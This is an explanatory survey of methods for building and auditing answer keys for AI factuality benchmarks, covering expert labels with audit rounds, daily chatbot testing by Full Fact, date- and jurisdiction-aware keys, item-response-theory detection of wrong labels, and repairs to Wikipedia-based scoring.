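Web pages and encyclopedias are poor answer keys for claims that require reading and comparing several research papers. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked whether specialists could supply the answers. They studied long research reports written by AI systems that search the web, and recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as public health and control theory. Each specialist had published at least one peer-reviewed, first-author paper in the area they were judging. The specialists proposed the research questions and chose the three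 reports they felt most confident about.

Huang and colleagues hid claims with known answers among those they gave the specialists to check. They made the false ones by altering real sentences to include errors that AI reports often contain, such as reversing cause and effect or applying a finding too broadly. The true ones were narrow statements that a cited source clearly supported. The specialists knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them, but they labeled only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

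Four in five of the hidden claims were false, so rejecting every claim would have scored 80%. At that ratio, the specialists must have missed between about a quarter and a half of the planted errors, depending on how many true claims they judged correctly. Many probably accepted statements that sounded reasonable. These were difficult claims in long technical reports, so we can infer little from the result about whether an expert can confirm a date of birth. But it does show that a specialist's first judgment is weak evidence when a claim takes hours to check.

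Huang and colleagues propose a procedure called Audit-then-Score, which makes the labels revisable:

1. Experts give each claim an initial label and a written reason.
2. A model under test labels the same claims. Where it disagrees with the key, it must submit evidence.
3. An auditor, who may be a person or another AI system, compares the two reasons and accepts the stronger one.
4. The benchmark's maintainers update the key, save it as a new version and score the model against it.

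Accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 90.9% over four rounds with human auditors. The AI systems that challenged the labels also became more capable from round to round, so the gain reflects better evidence as well as an easier task for the experts, who reviewed two competing explanations instead of searching the literature alone.

This procedure would fix some of Wikipedia's errors. If a key gave Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, and a model answered 34 and gave his birth year as evidence, an auditor could correct the key before scoring. But auditors would review only answers that differ from the key, so if a model has learned the same error from Wikipedia, its answer will match the key and no one will check it. Using different kinds of models, trained on different text, would reduce this risk.

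The procedure can also favour the models that helped revise the key. DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own checking system, beat SAFE by 27.5 points on a benchmark whose labels such systems had helped revise. Some of this lead may come from agreement with the revisions, although DeepFact-Eval also did well on outside datasets. Scores from different versions of the key are comparable only if the researchers regrade the older models.

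The British charity Full Fact took a smaller, more traditional approach in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026). Its fact checkers and data scientists put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They wrote their own benchmark answers and marked the responses by hand. They assessed accuracy and whether a chatbot admitted uncertainty, gave current information, stayed consistent and treated civic questions fairly.

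Chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. Repeating a question daily can reveal that a model is right on some days and wrong on others, which a single run would miss. But with only 22 questions, one disputed benchmark answer affects 4.5% of the set, so the results are better for finding types of error than for ranking close competitors. Full Fact also argues that AI companies should not assess their own work, an objection that applies to OpenAI's use of o3.

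### Answers that hold at a date or in a place

The errors about the United Kingdom's nations would be correct answers to a different question. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by recording a date for every judgment. Its dataset, JSFactCheckBench, has 1,913 claims from chatbots' answers to 85 questions about misleading information that circulated on Japanese social media. The dataset tests how well models check claims, so it can help researchers choose a grader.

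Niwa and colleagues tell the model the reference date, so it doesn't have to guess which period the answer key describes. One claim, with a reference date of 15 February 2026, is that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money. According to the evidence, the service is free, so the label is "refuted". If Japan later introduced a charge, the label would still be right for that date. About 46% of the questions have answers that could change.

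They also label each claim by its importance. The cost of the ambulance is a main claim, while a statement about hospital fees would be supplementary. Only a quarter of the claims were main ones, and all six models in the study checked the main claims less accurately than the supplementary ones. FActScore weights every fact equally, so its scores would not show this difference.

Niwa and colleagues allow evidence only from 1,397 web domains that they approved. These include government, university and company sites, newspapers, and 322 domains that the Japanese Wikipedia cites at least twice in articles on politics, incidents, disasters and elections. The researchers chose these 322 because Wikipedia's editors had repeatedly accepted them. They also used Wikipedia's lists of blogging services to decide which domains to exclude. The answer key therefore still depends partly on Wikipedia editors'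 judgment of sources, even though it does not rely on Wikipedia's sentences.

Even with these preparations, annotators could not settle 29.2% of the claims. Almost every claim had web pages for them to read, more than nine on average, so the usual problem was that the pages did not settle the claim. If one annotator found evidence and another did not, the label was based on the evidence found. This is sensible because failing to find a page is weaker evidence than finding one. A later check reached 94% agreement on 50 claims, but the new annotators received the passage that the first ones had used. They could confirm that the original annotators had read it correctly, but not that they had found the best source.

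Labeling this carefully costs about $7.50 per claim, which pays for three professional annotators. Labeling a biography for FActScore cost about $4, or 10 to 15 cents per fact, and usually involved one person. The work differs, but the newer labels still cost roughly 17 to 25 times as much per annotator.

Answer keys for rules that also vary by place need more than a date. *GT-FENG* (Feng, 2026) represents the right answer as a value *G*(*q*, *j*, *t*, *d*), where *q* is the quantity, *j* the jurisdiction, *t* the date and *d* the legal definition. An answer is correct only if it equals the value for all four parts of the question. If it is wrong, a program searches a set of documented rules for the wrong value and reports which parts of the question would have to change to make it correct.

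Feng tested this on income limits for Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrongly gave a limit of 41% for parents in Oklahoma in July 2025. That was Iowa's limit at the time, but it was also Oklahoma's limit in 2018 and, under another way of counting income, in 2022. The error may have come from confusing the two states or from using an old figure, and the answer alone is not enough to tell which.

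Where a wrong answer seems to come from depends on which documented rules it is compared with. When Feng compared the wrong answers only with other states' current limits, 37 of Claude's 62 and 47 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 68 seemed to come from another state. After he added the full records of the state in the question, only eight and 15 still matched other states alone. More than half of the wrong answers matched two or more documented rules. Some matches will be coincidences because a long table contains many numbers, so the method measures how many nearby values would match by chance. The study covers one policy area and leaves out questions on which a model changed its answer between attempts.

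The same approach could improve tests based on Wikipedia. If the answer key also listed answers that were correct earlier or are correct in other places, graders could tell an outdated answer, such as "Ray Allen" for basketball's three-point record, from an invented one. The outdated answer would still be wrong, and somebody would have to compile the history for every question.

### Finding bad answers from the pattern of scores

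Checking every gold answer by hand is expensive, but models' own results can indicate where to look. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a method from the study of exams. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. The probability that model *m* matches the key on question *i* is

*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*)·σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

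Here θ is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. σ is the curve that rises from 0 to 1, and *a* controls how steeply it rises. Very weak models match the key with probability *c*, and very strong ones with probability *d*. On a sound question, *d* should be near 1.

For each question, the program fits the curve twice, once with *d* = 1, where stronger models match the key more often, and once with *d* = 0, where they match it less often. If the *d* = 0 curve fits better, the key is suspect. One flagged item asked about business etiquette in Japan, and the preferred answer in the key was that women are expected to lead business meetings.

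Land and Bikel applied this to 114 models and almost 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong labels. Across all 874 flagged items, 81% were wrong or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the others. GPT-5.4 produced the labels behind these figures by combining several strong models' judgments, so the 95% partly reflects agreement among models. But people who inspected the flagged items did find recognisable causes, including errors copied from older benchmarks.

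None of the seven benchmarks is a factuality test based on Wikipedia. The method should work on such a test when strong models know the right answer from other sources. It could be particularly useful for SimpleQA, whose faulty questions *SimpleQA Verified* found by hand. But it would fail where models have all learned Wikipedia's mistake, because the strongest models would then match the key most often. It could also flag a correct answer if strong models shared a misconception, so a person still has to check each item.

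### Repairs that keep Wikipedia

Researchers can fix several faults without giving up Wikipedia's breadth and low cost. The simplest repair is to report contradicted claims separately from claims that Wikipedia does not mention. Suppose two models produced these invented results:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 80% | 85% |
| Contradicted | 5% | 12% |
| Not mentioned | 15% | 3% |
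| **Possible accuracy** | **80% to 95%** | **85% to 88%** |

FActScore would rank model B first. If Wikipedia and the grader are right about everything they decide, model A could be as much as ten points more accurate than model B or as much as eight points less. Model A's range is too wide for the test to settle the comparison. The third label does make grading harder. Song and colleagues report that models generally did worse when asked for three labels, although GPT-4o gave the most balanced results when the researchers collected three labels and then merged two.

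The second repair is to publish the snapshot's date with the score and put that date in the prompt. The answer to "Who is the pope?" has changed since the April 2023 snapshot, so the question becomes "Who was the pope on 1 April 2023?" This takes almost no work, but it works only for facts recorded in the snapshot, and it tests what a model knows about the past rather than whether its answers are current. To test current answers, researchers have to replace the snapshot and recheck the questions.

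Benchmark builders can also remove questions whose answers conflict with other parts of Wikipedia, using CLAIRE to find candidates and people to confirm them. At the rate found in AmbigQA, this would remove about 40 of every 1,000 questions, including some with correct answers. That is reasonable when questions are plentiful, but it may leave fewer on history and other subjects where articles conflict more often.

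The remaining repair is to recheck a random sample of claims outside Wikipedia. If *F* is the share of claims that the grader accepted, *r* the share of rejected claims that turn out to be true, and *a* the share of accepted claims that turn out to be false, then

estimated accuracy = *F*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *F*)*r*

Suppose a model scores 85%. Researchers check 200 rejected claims and find that 60 are true, so *r* is 30%. They also check 200 accepted claims and find that four are false, so *a* is 2%. The estimated share of true claims is 85% × 0.98 + 15% × 0.30 = 87.8%, with a 95% margin of error of about two points. Checking only the rejected claims would have given 89.5%, because the false claims among those accepted would still count as true.

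At $7.50 per claim, these 400 checks would cost $3,000, while checking every claim in 500 biographies with 35 facts each would cost about $131,000. Researchers would need to repeat the sample for each model, because Wikipedia can omit more of one model's true claims than another's. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many checks, so sampling is practical for correcting a large bias but expensive for separating two models a point apart. Some claims will remain undecided after the second check, as 29.2% did in JSFactCheckBench. Researchers should then publish a range of scores, counting the undecided claims as false at one end and true at the other.
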